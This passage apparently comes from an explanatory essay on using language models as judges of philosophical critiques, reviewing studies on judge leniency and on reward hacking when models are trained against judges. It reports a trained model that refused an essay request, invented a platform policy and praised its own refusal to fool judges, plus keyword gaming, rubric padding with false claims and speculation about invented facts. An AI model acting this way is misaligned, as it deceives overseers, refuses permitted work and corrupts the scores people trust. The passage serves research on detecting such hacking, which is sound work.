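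Opus was better at telling which counterexamples were stronger. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each person, and from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people. So Opus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, despite being much more lenient. A judge like this could do well on LMCA's published score, which ignores overall leniency, and still approve many bad arguments.

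The study doesn't show whether Opus is lenient toward all counterexamples or especially toward its own, because the human judges assessed only counterexamples that Opus had written. The same question arises in LMCA if models A and B are the same model. The human judges also decided only whether a case fits a definition, which is a narrower task than judging how much an objection weakens an essay.

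Repeating the process for 50 rounds, in chains that mixed three other models, lengthened the average definition from 11 words to 95. But by Opus's ratings, accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 per cent. The models were then mostly repairing faults that didn't exist, often by adding exceptions to a list. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality, and wonder whether this also affects how they judge arguments.

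### Training a model against the judge

The LMCA researchers see their trained judge as a step towards a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training to teach it to produce higher-scoring ones. They expect a major problem to be reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better.

The closest experiment used judges that worked almost exactly like the Qwen judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained other models to get a high expected score from those judges. The tasks were ordinary user requests, not philosophical critiques.

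Before training, judges that scored answers without reasoning agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.88 for the largest, but they failed as training signals. Most of the models trained against them eventually earned nearly the maximum score from their judges, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same answers rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. The Qwen judge's low error on stored critiques is similar to these judges' early agreement, so it doesn't show that the Qwen judge would work as a training signal.

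Liu and colleagues read the answers of one model trained against a judge that reasoned before scoring, and found that it had learned to deceive both that judge and gpt-oss-120b. Such judges had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to the models trained against them. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, invented a platform policy against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark. On that benchmark's creative writing tasks, this small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

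A better judge may not help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. With a weak judge in medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all judged unmet rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. A stronger judge kept this share between 15 and 21 per cent. Even with the stronger judge, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 86 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78 per cent when they didn't. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so training produced longer answers with more false claims.

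LMCA's overall rating accounts for errors and irrelevant material, which should make padding less effective. But its rubric has other gaps that a model could exploit. Raters don't have to check empirical claims that are hard to verify, so a model could learn to support its objections with plausible invented facts. It could also learn to write vague sentences that hint at a good objection. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often gave credit for claims an answer had only implied, and LMCA's raters sometimes disagreed about how much credit a hint deserved.

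A model can also raise its score by using wording that the judge favours. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that exploited a judge's preference for certain keywords by beginning every explanation with a stock passage full of them. A model trained against an LMCA judge might similarly write in every critique that it had found a central and unaddressed flaw.

Researchers can watch for reward hacking by using a second judge that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from a different family regrade answers every 20 training steps, and treats a growing gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of reward hacking. To counter it, the paper leaves out some of the rubric's criteria during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give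 a judge known biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit one. Researchers could do the same with an LMCA judge, for example by adding a small bonus for length and checking how soon the critiques grow longer.

But a second model can share the first one's weaknesses, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did. The safest check is to have experts rate some of the new critiques during training without seeing the judge's scores. At ten minutes each, 50 critiques would take a little over eight hours, so a team could do this a few times in a training run but not at every step.
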